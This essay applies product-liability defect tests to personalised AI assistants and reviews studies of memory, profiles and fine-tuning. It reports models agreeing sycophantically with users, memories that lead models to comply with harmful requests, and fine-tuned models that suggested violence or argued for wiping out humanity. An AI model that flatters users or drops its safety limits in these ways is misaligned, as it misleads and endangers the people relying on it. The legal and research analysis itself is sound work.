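# Defining a defect when an AI system's behaviour is personalised to each user

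## What a defect is, and why personalised AI makes it hard to define

Product liability law lets people injured by a product claim compensation from the company that made or sold it. A claim usually depends on whether the product had a defect, and courts have spent decades working out what counts as a defect in bottles, trucks, kitchen knives and medicines. An AI system is *personalised* if its behaviour towards a user depends on stored or supplied information about that user, and the established definitions fit such systems badly. A personalised assistant may answer the same question cautiously for one person and encouragingly for another, while working exactly as its developer built it. Anyone who wants to call it faulty, in court or in a safety test, needs to specify what a sound system would have done and for which user.

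### Three kinds of defect

American courts sort defects into three kinds. The usual definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law that courts can choose to follow. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an American law textbook, reprints them.

A bicycle that leaves the factory with a cracked brake cable has a *manufacturing defect*. It departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if everyone at the factory took all possible care. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Juries in California can also find a manufacturing defect if the product differs "from other typical units of the same product line", under the Judicial Council of California's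 *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction.

Now suppose that every bicycle of the model has brakes too weak to hold on a hill because the engineer designed them that way. Each unit matches the drawings, but the drawings are faulty. This is a *design defect*. The bicycle would instead have a *warning defect* if its brakes were sound but gripped poorly for the first few minutes in heavy rain, and the manual didn't mention this to riders, who had no other way of knowing.

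The label matters because it determines what the injured person has to prove. CALI's chapter includes a Texas case about a pickup truck whose rear axle assembly came apart. The owner said this made him hit two parked cars, while Ford said the collision broke the axle. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had asked the jury only whether the truck was unreasonably dangerous, not whether it departed from Ford's specifications. The jurors might have had a bad design in mind, and in Texas a design claim requires proof that a safer alternative existed.

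When a product's design is bad, there is no flawless unit to compare it with, so courts use two other tests. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually judged against a feasible safer design.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) applies the consumer's expectations to foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Those expectations can also protect the maker. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of notes for trial judges, gives the example of a knife, which a reasonable consumer expects to be sharp, so its sharpness is not a defect even though it is dangerous. In the risk-utility test, the safer design is called a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a feasible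 design that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. States differ over when each test applies. The California Supreme Court has accepted both since 1978, while the New Jersey notes advise judges that in most cases the jury needs to consider only the question about a safer design.

### The European rule for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) uses a single definition, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Leaving out the American categories keeps the definition flexible, but according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), it also leaves the required level of safety almost entirely to the courts.

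The Directive's definition of a product expressly includes software. Its preamble lists AI systems as an example and explains that software counts whether it is stored on the user's device or accessed over a network. This matters for AI assistants because most of them run on their developers' computers. The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. It also excludes services as such, and the line between software supplied as a service and a genuine service is not yet clear. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules on this, the European Law Institute tentatively suggests asking who is really using the software. Someone driving her own car decides when to start it and where to steer, whereas a taxi passenger leaves those decisions to the company. Someone who types prompts into a chatbot is more like the driver, so on this view the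 chatbot is a product.

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products from 9 December itself uncovered, because the 1985 directive that it replaces continues to cover only products from before that date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by moving the date back a day. Member states have until 9 December to write the new rules into national law, and not all are ready. A press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced in October that the German parliament had passed its law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

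### What changes when a system adapts

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*, which developers set by training. When a user asks a question, the model computes a reply from its weights and the text it receives, called its input. Chance aside, if one model answers two users differently, the cause is the input or the weights. *Adaptation* is any change in behaviour produced by one of three mechanisms, which differ in what the system stores, where it stores it and who can change it.

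*Memory* is facts or summaries about a user that a system keeps between conversations and later gives to the model. The entries are commonly plain text ("vegetarian", "is studying for a law exam") stored in a database on the provider's computers, and the model's weights do not change. The system often writes the entries itself from things the user mentions in passing. Many products let the user read the list, delete an entry or switch memory off. The provider controls the rest, including which entries go into the input for a given question, and this selection is much harder for the user to see.

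*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the model's weights, here using the data of one user or customer. It produces either an altered copy of the model or a small file of adjustments that the provider loads on top of the original. Neither stores what was learned as a list of facts, so a user cannot open it and delete a line, and even an engineer cannot easily find the numbers that a particular document changed. Whoever controls the training can go back to an earlier copy or train again. In practice, that is the developer or a business customer that has paid for its own version.

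*In-context adaptation* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its current input, with no change to its weights. The text may be the user's messages, a document the user has pasted in, or standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Users can change their own text by rephrasing or starting again, but they often cannot see the company's instructions. Memory entries also reach the model as text in its input, so memory and in-context adaptation overlap while the model is answering. But a new conversation starts without the text of the old one unless the system has saved some of it as memory.

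A user's *history* is everything that a system holds or has been shown about that user when it answers. Two users with different histories can receive different behaviour from identical weights. An inspector who suspects a manufacturing defect in a bicycle can compare it with the drawings or with another bicycle. A personalised assistant has no typical unit to compare against. The developer meant it to differ between users, so a difference between two users' assistants is not evidence that something went wrong. Checking the assistant against its design is also of limited help, because the design specifies an *adaptation policy*, the rules and training that determine how a system turns a user's history into behaviour, rather than the answers themselves. A policy that looks sensible may still produce a terrible answer for a history that nobody thought to try.

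Lawyers noticed part of this problem before AI assistants had memories. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes a hypothetical system that reads medical scans and keeps learning after it is sold. If it becomes better at finding some abnormalities but much worse at finding others, an injured patient could allege a design defect, arguing that its designers should have built it to learn differently. If the maker had promised that the system would also learn from radiologists' corrections but left that feature out by oversight, the claim could be for a manufacturing defect. In these examples the problem arises because the system changes over time, and an inspector could still test its current version. A personalised assistant's behaviour also depends on each user's history with it, so even on a single day an inspector would have as many versions to test as there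 are histories.

### What "misaligned" can mean

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to act as people want, and researchers call a system *misaligned* when it does not. The term does not specify which people, or which of the things they want.

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write an advertisement that leaves out the damp in the bedroom. If the assistant mentions the damp anyway, it is misaligned with the user's *instructions*. If it leaves the damp out and a tenant later sues him, it has followed his instructions but damaged his *interests*. If the developer has published a rule that the assistant must not help to deceive anybody, leaving the damp out also departs from the *developer's stated intentions*. The tenant has a stake too, so an assistant can satisfy its user and its developer and still be misaligned with the *interests of others*.

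Of these four senses, only departure from the developer's stated intentions closely resembles a manufacturing defect, because the behaviour departs from an intended design, as the cracked brake cable does. In the other three senses, a system may be misaligned while doing exactly what its developer intended, and a complaint about it is then a complaint about the design. Personalisation also makes the senses more likely to conflict, because a single user's history can contain both an instruction and evidence that following it would be bad for that user.

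### Borrowing a legal standard

Neither design test was written as a definition of misalignment. To use one that way is a proposal, and it needs an argument.

This approach has several advantages. Both tests focus on the product rather than its maker's state of mind, and the California Supreme Court said explicitly that jurors must judge the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. In Europe, the European Law Institute reads the Directive's definition as requiring no examination of the code, because a defect depends on how the software behaves in operation. People who evaluate AI models also rely largely on behaviour, because they can observe what a model does far more easily than they can explain it. Sharkey describes the rationale for liability as deterrence, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its product and add precautions before anyone gets hurt.

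Courts award compensation after harm, whereas alignment researchers also judge behaviour that has harmed nobody. If a model lies to its testers in a simulated task, nobody has a claim, but the lie may still be an important finding. Even people who are harmed may have no claim. The European Union limits compensation under the Directive to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property that is not purely professional, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. The European Law Institute acknowledges that many harms typical of AI, such as manipulation and the exploitation of a person's vulnerabilities, will often fall outside that list. A safety standard also hardly covers an assistant that is merely useless, though its user might well complain that it ignores instructions.

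A court's finding of defect can also rest on facts about the lawsuit. Under the Directive, if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the company rebuts this. The rule is sensible for a trial, where one side holds most of the documents, but it concerns the company's conduct in court and provides little information about the software. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An alignment researcher, however, has more reason to worry about a fault that no available method can find. So if the tests are worth borrowing, the part to borrow is the definitions of a defect, not the rules on who pays and who must prove what.

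### Three users and one question

In a hypothetical case, three people use the same assistant, which runs on the same model weights for all of them. Each takes a prescription drug and asks, in the same words, whether to stop taking it because they feel well. None names the drug or the condition it treats.

User A has no history. The system has no memory entries about A, and the question is the first message of the first conversation.

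User B has used the assistant for some time. The assistant's memory of B records that B once had a psychiatric crisis and that B likes encouragement. The model receives both entries along with the question.

User C has told the assistant to always support his decisions. The model receives that instruction and the question, but no information about his health beyond what the question contains.

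## How memory, conversation and fine-tuning change what a model does

Researchers test whether a history changes a model's behaviour by asking the model the same question with and without it. Much of this work measures *sycophancy*, which means agreeing too much with a user or mirroring the user's views or self-image too closely. Sycophancy is an obvious worry for users B and C, because B likes encouragement and C has told the assistant to support whatever he decides.

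### Real conversations and memory profiles

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used conversation histories from real people. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent the study's chatbot the text questions they would normally ask an AI assistant. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's questions in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, with a range of 14 to 277. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and asked them new questions.

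They measured two kinds of sycophancy separately. *Agreement sycophancy* is behaviour that "excessively mirrors a user's positive self-image through overly agreeable or flattering responses". *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. A model can show either without the other. For example, it might describe a news story from a conservative user's angle without endorsing anything the user has said.

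The test of agreement used ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. Each dilemma ended with a version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no wrongdoing. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

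Five models answered the dilemmas without any context and then with three kinds of context. The first was a student's full conversation. The second was a memory profile that summarised the student based on that conversation. The researchers supplied this profile together with an instruction to personalise. The third was a control, a set of synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks that were as long as the student's conversation but contained nothing about the student. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context, followed by the estimated change in percentage points.

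| Model | No context | Synthetic conversation | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 36% | no rise reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini (OpenAI) | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 (OpenAI) | 41% | no rise reported | no significant change | no significant change |

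The synthetic conversations cannot personalise the model's answers, yet for GPT 4.1 Mini they raised sycophancy about as much as the student's own conversation did. The rise after the student's conversation may therefore have little to do with the student. Some models seem to become more agreeable whenever a long text precedes the question. Anyone who compared only answers with and without a history would wrongly attribute this part of the change to the user.

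The memory profiles had much larger effects on Gemini and Claude than the synthetic text did. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Their study design cannot separate the two effects. Agreement sycophancy was not significantly associated with the students' gender or politics, or with how well the models captured their personalities.

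In the test of perspective sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one possible government policy on topics such as taxes and immigration, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer matched their own political views. On average, having the conversation made no significant difference, but it did make a difference when the model could work out the student's politics. The students also rated the accuracy of the model's guess about their views on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a rise in perspective sycophancy of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Although the average difference was not significant, the students rated the two answers differently in 48% of pairs.

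This is a small study of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini wrote the chatbot's side of every conversation. The researchers had to build their own memory profiles because developers do not let outside programs use the memory features of their commercial chatbots. Llama's figures are also less reliable than the others because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, and the researchers excluded 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones from its results.

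### Separating the user's profile from other text

A larger experiment at Meta separates some of the things that a history contains. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to coax 14 models into agreeing. Each message came from an invented person, or *persona*. The researchers counted only *inappropriate agreement*, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist. A measure that counted all agreement as sycophancy would penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right.

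Each model received every message under 13 conditions. The model might be given a one-paragraph profile of the persona who was speaking, a profile of someone else, or no profile. It might also be given a conversation of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). This was a conversation with a persona, a conversation about mathematics, science and coding, or a mixture of the two.

The matched profile, placed directly before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Another person's profile made little difference, and the technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Without any profile, conversations with a persona raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that persona was not the current speaker. So a profile has to match the speaker to have much effect, but a conversation full of personal material can have a smaller effect even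 if it doesn't match.

The profile's position also affected its own contribution, which fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when the technical conversation came between the profile and the message. The same memory entry may therefore have less influence on an answer late in a long conversation than at the start of a new one.

All 14 models rose with the matched profile, but by very different amounts, such as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The personas were synthetic and the messages were written to elicit agreement, so these figures measure sensitivity under provocation and don't measure how often real users receive bad answers.

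The two studies got different results for neutral text, which raised sycophancy in three of Jain and colleagues' models but slightly lowered it on average in Meta's study. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that neutral text had no effect in the one model they tested it on. The filler, the models and the scoring all differed, so the results may not really conflict. The evidence for the effect of a matched profile is stronger, because a similar paragraph about somebody else hardly changed the answers.

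Kelley and Riedl also found that personalisation made models' answers to dilemmas gentler without changing their verdicts. They gave nine models randomly generated personas, with no instruction on how to use them, and compared each personalised answer with a generic one. A judge model picked the answer that showed more of a given quality, so 50% means no difference. On dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 63.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 68.3%, but it assigned more responsibility to the user in 50.3%.

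Other tasks gave different results. When users asked for open-ended personal advice, the personalised answer was more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8% of comparisons, so knowing about the user made models more likely to challenge that framing. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, since an adviser has reason to question the user and a peer has reason to get along with them. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in subject and format.

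Jain and colleagues did find that memory profiles changed verdicts on dilemmas from this forum. This may be because their models had been told to personalise and Kelley and Riedl's had not. The studies also differ in other ways, so this is a guess, but a developer could test it by varying only the instruction.

### What memory systems store and retrieve

A memory can spoil an answer without making it sycophantic. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, study *over-personalisation*, the use of personal information where it does not belong, and divide it into three kinds:

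- *Irrelevance* means bringing the user's life into an unrelated answer, such as mentioning a love of cooking when the user asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS.
- *Repetition* means returning to the same few memories, so that answers to different questions come out alike. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between all pairs of answers.
- *Sycophancy* here includes accepting a false statement, taking the user's side in every moral dispute, and confirming a "memory" of something that the user never told the system.

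The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users, whose histories come from a public collection of long dialogues. Hu and colleagues tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the score without memory.

Part of that fall is almost automatic, because a model with no information about a user cannot bring irrelevant personal details into its answers and so scores close to 100 out of 100 on irrelevance. The sycophancy scores are better evidence. On questions containing a false factual statement, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with it.

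The researchers traced the problem to two causes. The memory systems retrieved entries even for questions on unrelated subjects, and the models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much weight per token as the question itself. Filtering or compressing the memories raised scores by up to 20%, but the most effective methods often made the models worse at recalling and using relevant information about the user.

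A mistaken belief in memory can also change the answer to a plain factual question. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, with and without a memory that pointed to the wrong answer (the user's school had taught that it is). With these memories in its input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. In further tests of three memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed the model's bad use of that information.

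Some systems also decide what to remember, so a passing remark can become a lasting assumption. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an AI agent that throwing things away is always a mistake and wants to follow a method called Sentimental Archiving, in which nothing is thrown out. The agent records this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, but the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

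Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks of this type on 16 models, using two agent programs. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. Because the agents chose what to save, some of the gap could reflect claims they would have accepted anyway. But when the researchers firmly told one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save the claim, its failures fell back to the level of runs with no saved note, which is good evidence that the notes themselves cause failures.

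### Memories that make harmful requests look legitimate

Memory can make a model's answers sycophantic or irrelevant, and it can also lead the model to answer a request it should have refused. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) calls this *intent legitimation*. A true and innocent memory suggests an innocent reason for a harmful request, and the model complies. This can happen without anyone planting a false memory or trying to trick the system. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows about a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

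Guo and colleagues' benchmark, PS-Bench, puts the same harmful requests to a model with and without memories of ordinary life. The requests cover eight areas, including self-harm, medical and financial wrongdoing, and privacy. They combined five models with five memory systems and found that memory raised the rate of harmful answers in every combination. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, from 23.1% of requests to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini. The largest was 243.7%, from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

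To find out which memories increased harmful answers, the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as depression, illness or shortage of money. The rate of harmful answers rose mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request, and otherwise stayed stable or fell. This fits the explanation that the memory makes the request seem justified, and it counts against the idea that any extra text weakens a model's refusals.

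The effect also varied between users. Guo and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests to sound like each persona and tested them on one of the models, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with a memory system. The largest increase was for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routine, had the lowest rate of harmful answers and only a slight increase. With so few personas, this is only a hint about bereaved people, but it is an uncomfortable one because user B's history also contains a crisis.

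A simple countermeasure cut harmful answers by about 27% on average. Before answering, the system looked for memories that might excuse the request and added a reminder not to use them that way. However, one of the three memory systems tested also became noticeably worse at ordinary personalisation. PS-Bench relies partly on synthetic dialogues and tests single requests, so it does not show what happens when a user keeps asking.

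### Fine-tuning on narrow or harmless data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its side effects can appear in answers unrelated to the training data. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) takes the experiment as its starting point.

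*Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose, so the code alone does not explain the behaviour. Researchers have not settled on an explanation. The model may learn something about the intentions behind the examples, or the cause may be a general "misaligned persona" inside the model or properties of the training process.

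Domingues and colleagues carried out a broader test. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out any test question on the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate of a misbehaviour, their score for the change is

(*r* after training − *r* before training) / (1 − *r* before training)

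A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it has moved halfway to the worst possible rate. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these scored close to zero.

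The results at the extremes call for some caution. Ministral lost more than six percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the training method may not have reached enough of it to have much effect. The researchers also trained each combination only once. Short tests can miss changes in behaviour. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

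Other follow-ups suggest that the phenomenon is real but inconsistent. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a single model by training on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to correct the model and even protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies across questions and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts which questions will be affected.

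Few users' data will resemble sabotaged code, so experiments with harmless data are closer to ordinary personalisation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that earlier studies found fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two small, older models complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code. The format of the data may matter as well as the content. A study described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) sets out one proposed explanation, that safety training is brittle to begin with, so almost any later training can disturb it. But Domingues and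 colleagues' control models also learned from harmless data and barely changed. The risk evidently depends on the model, the data and the training settings.

None of these safety experiments trained a model on one person's data. Jain and colleagues mention a project by Jones and colleagues that did fine-tune models on individuals' social media posts, but the findings they cite are about people's reactions to the result, which many called creepy or invasive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

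Someone who fine-tunes an assistant on their old letters to teach it their style could also change its judgement or its refusals, but nobody has measured how likely that is. The case for this risk is stronger when the data contain bad advice. For example, a trader who trained an assistant on years of his own reckless tips would come fairly close to repeating Rao and colleagues' experiment.

### Four things that adaptation can change

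Adaptation can change an answer's *tone*, the *information selected* for it, the *judgement* it expresses about what is true or advisable, and the *safety limits* that determine what the system refuses to do. The phrase "adapts to the user" is too coarse because it does not distinguish between these changes. For the question about stopping medication, the table compares user B with user A, who has no history, on each kind of change.

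| What changes | What might happen to user B | Who measured this kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | B gets the same advice as A, in gentler words | Kelley and Riedl |
| Information selected | B's answer mentions the earlier crisis, or leaves out a risk that might cause alarm | Hu and colleagues; in part Jain and colleagues, whose models chose which policy to explain |
| Judgement | The assistant tells A to ask a doctor first but tells B that stopping is fine | Jain and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Kelley and Riedl, Xiang and colleagues, Mao and colleagues |
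| Safety limits | B gets instructions that the assistant would refuse to give A | Guo and colleagues for memory; Domingues and colleagues and the studies of harmless data for fine-tuning |

The four can change independently. Kelley and Riedl's models, for example, became gentler but blamed the user just as much. Testing one is therefore a poor substitute for testing another, and none of these studies measured all four for the same users. The gap is widest for fine-tuning on personal data, where there is an effect on tone but little evidence about the other three.

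The numbers also come from particular models, many of them from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' study. In Mao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs with one agent program and 53.5% with the other, while the later GPT-6-Sol failed in 15.2% and 12.7%. Even so, saving the user's claim to memory still more than doubled the failure rate among the newer generations in that study.

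## Which thing is judged: the model, the user's version or the rules of adaptation

Suppose the assistant tells user B that it is fine to stop the medication because B feels well. B stops taking it and becomes seriously ill. User A, who has no history, asked the same question, and the assistant told A to speak to a doctor first. Before anyone can decide whether the assistant is defective, they have to choose which of three things they are judging:

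- The *base model* is the set of weights that A, B and C share, without anybody's history.
- The *user's version* is the system that one user meets, meaning the base model together with that user's history and any fine-tuning on that user's data.
- The *adaptation policy* produces the versions that all users meet.

### What B would have to prove

If the base model is at fault, B's bad answer results from a design defect that all users share. An investigator can test this fairly easily by asking the question many times with no user history and counting the bad answers. The sound answer to A counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The weights also determine how strongly a model reacts to a note that the user likes encouragement, and Jain and colleagues found that some models reacted far more than others to memory profiles. To repair the fault, the developer would have to retrain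 or replace the model, which could change the answers given to users who had no complaint.

It is debatable whether a model's weights have a design. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers find the weights through automated trial and error, so the weights are "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that a company's standing instructions to the model are plausibly part of its design. But if the complaint is that the developer tested the model too little, he thinks asking an American jury about an alternative design is confusing, or at best a roundabout way of asking about testing. He would rely mainly on negligence law, which requires the developer to take reasonable care.

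If only B's version is at fault, the bad answer resembles a manufacturing defect in a single bicycle. To prove this, B needs a record of what the model received with the question, including the memory entries, the earlier messages and the company's instructions. The provider holds most of this. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a court's disclosure order can extend to documents that the company has to compile specially. If a product cannot keep logs that the law requires, the court presumes that it is defective. Deleting a memory entry may be enough to repair B's version, but it does not help other users with similar entries.

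If the adaptation policy is at fault, B has found a design defect in the rules that apply to everyone. One bad answer is weak evidence of this, because chance affects what a model writes. B would need to show that the assistant tends to give worse medical advice to people with similar histories. The repair might be a rule that lets a user's taste for encouragement affect the wording of medical advice but not its substance. Such a rule would also protect people whom the assistant has not yet harmed. But it could make the assistant worse at using relevant memories, as the most effective filters that Hu and colleagues tried often did.

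An investigator can often narrow down the cause by testing the system with different user histories. If the bad answer appears without any history, that suggests a problem in the base model. If it appears only when a history like B's is loaded, including those of invented users, that suggests a problem in the policy or in the way the weights respond to such histories. If the logs show that the system broke its own rules, for example by loading another customer's memories, the fault may be confined to B's version.

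The choice could also affect other users' claims. The Directive's preamble allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The European Union justifies this by the very high safety expectations for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, so it may not extend to chatbots. If it did, a court would have to decide what counts as a series, and B's case might help everyone whose assistant runs on the same policy, or nobody else if each user's version is its own series.

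### Departures from a published specification

Some developers publish a specification of how their assistants should behave. Suppose the specification for B's assistant prohibits it from encouraging people to stop prescribed medication without medical advice. The answer to B clearly departs from this, so there is a simple argument that B's version has a manufacturing defect, with the specification taking the place of the bicycle's drawings. On this argument, the lack of a typical unit no longer matters, and in an American court B would not have to prove that a safer design existed or that the developer was careless.

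However, unlike the drawings of a bicycle, which describe its parts, a specification like this describes results. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors register certain physical triggers, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is still hurt. The developer of an AI safeguard usually intends the safe outcome itself, such as "filter harmful content". Anything harmful that gets through is then contrary to the developer's intention, even if the filter was built carefully and the failure was unavoidable. If every such departure counts as a malfunction, the developer is liable for every failure of the safeguard.

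That would penalise developers for adding safeguards. One company might have no rule about medication, and its assistant might give dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 conversations on the subject. A competitor might adopt a strict rule and a filter that reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. Only the competitor's assistant can depart from a rule, so on this argument only the safer assistant would have a manufacturing defect. Companies would have a reason to publish vague specifications, or none.

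A malfunction can instead be defined by how a product performs, not by what its maker intended. This approach relies on section 402A of the American Law Institute's older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Lawyers usually assume that the section was written with manufacturing defects in mind, but it can also be read as a rule about products that malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. A safeguard would then be defective only if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People who have received an adequate warning don't expect a filter to catch everything, so one failure would not automatically be a defect. American courts would be reinterpreting a familiar rule, because most states have adopted strict liability as section 402A describes it, while the newer *Restatement* is not yet widely accepted, according to the European Law Institute.

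This solution removes the penalty but relies heavily on warnings. It would work less well in Europe because, under the Directive's preamble, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice under the chat window that the system may make mistakes would not settle B's case there.

Another option is to treat only extreme behaviour as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan proposes letting an injured person take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. One of his examples is a model that actively validates a user's clearly psychotic delusions. Similarly, under the Directive, a court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use, although the company can rebut this presumption.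 As the European Law Institute observes, applying the presumption requires some initial idea of what the product should never do. A published specification could help to supply that idea without every departure from the specification counting as a defect.

Even with these adjustments, "manufacturing defect" is usually the wrong term for B's case. If the assistant followed its rules and B's history led to the bad answer, a similar history will probably lead to another bad answer, so the rules need to change. The term fits better when the system fails to carry out its own policy, for example by dropping a safety instruction because a conversation has become too long.

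### Learning and control in European law

The Directive has a single standard for defects, so a European court doesn't have to choose between a manufacturing defect and a design defect. It still has to decide which facts to consider and at what time to judge the product. Article 7(2)(c) requires the court to consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product goes on the market.

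The reason, given in Recital 32 of the preamble, is that people can legitimately expect developers to design software that does not behave hazardously. A manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, and it has a poor defence if it argues that nobody could have predicted what the product would learn. Not every injury proves a defect, however, because the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety.

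The European Law Institute reads Article 7(2)(c) as meaning that a hazardous ability to learn can itself be the defect. In B's case, the assistant may have recorded B's liking for encouragement months after its release, but it had the ability to record and act on that preference from the start. This reading comes close to judging the adaptation policy, though the Directive doesn't use that term.

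A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. That rule suits a bicycle, which the maker no longer controls once it leaves the shop, but it is a poor fit for an online assistant, which the maker may still control. Under Article 7(2)(e), if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, the court considers the moment when the product leaves that control.

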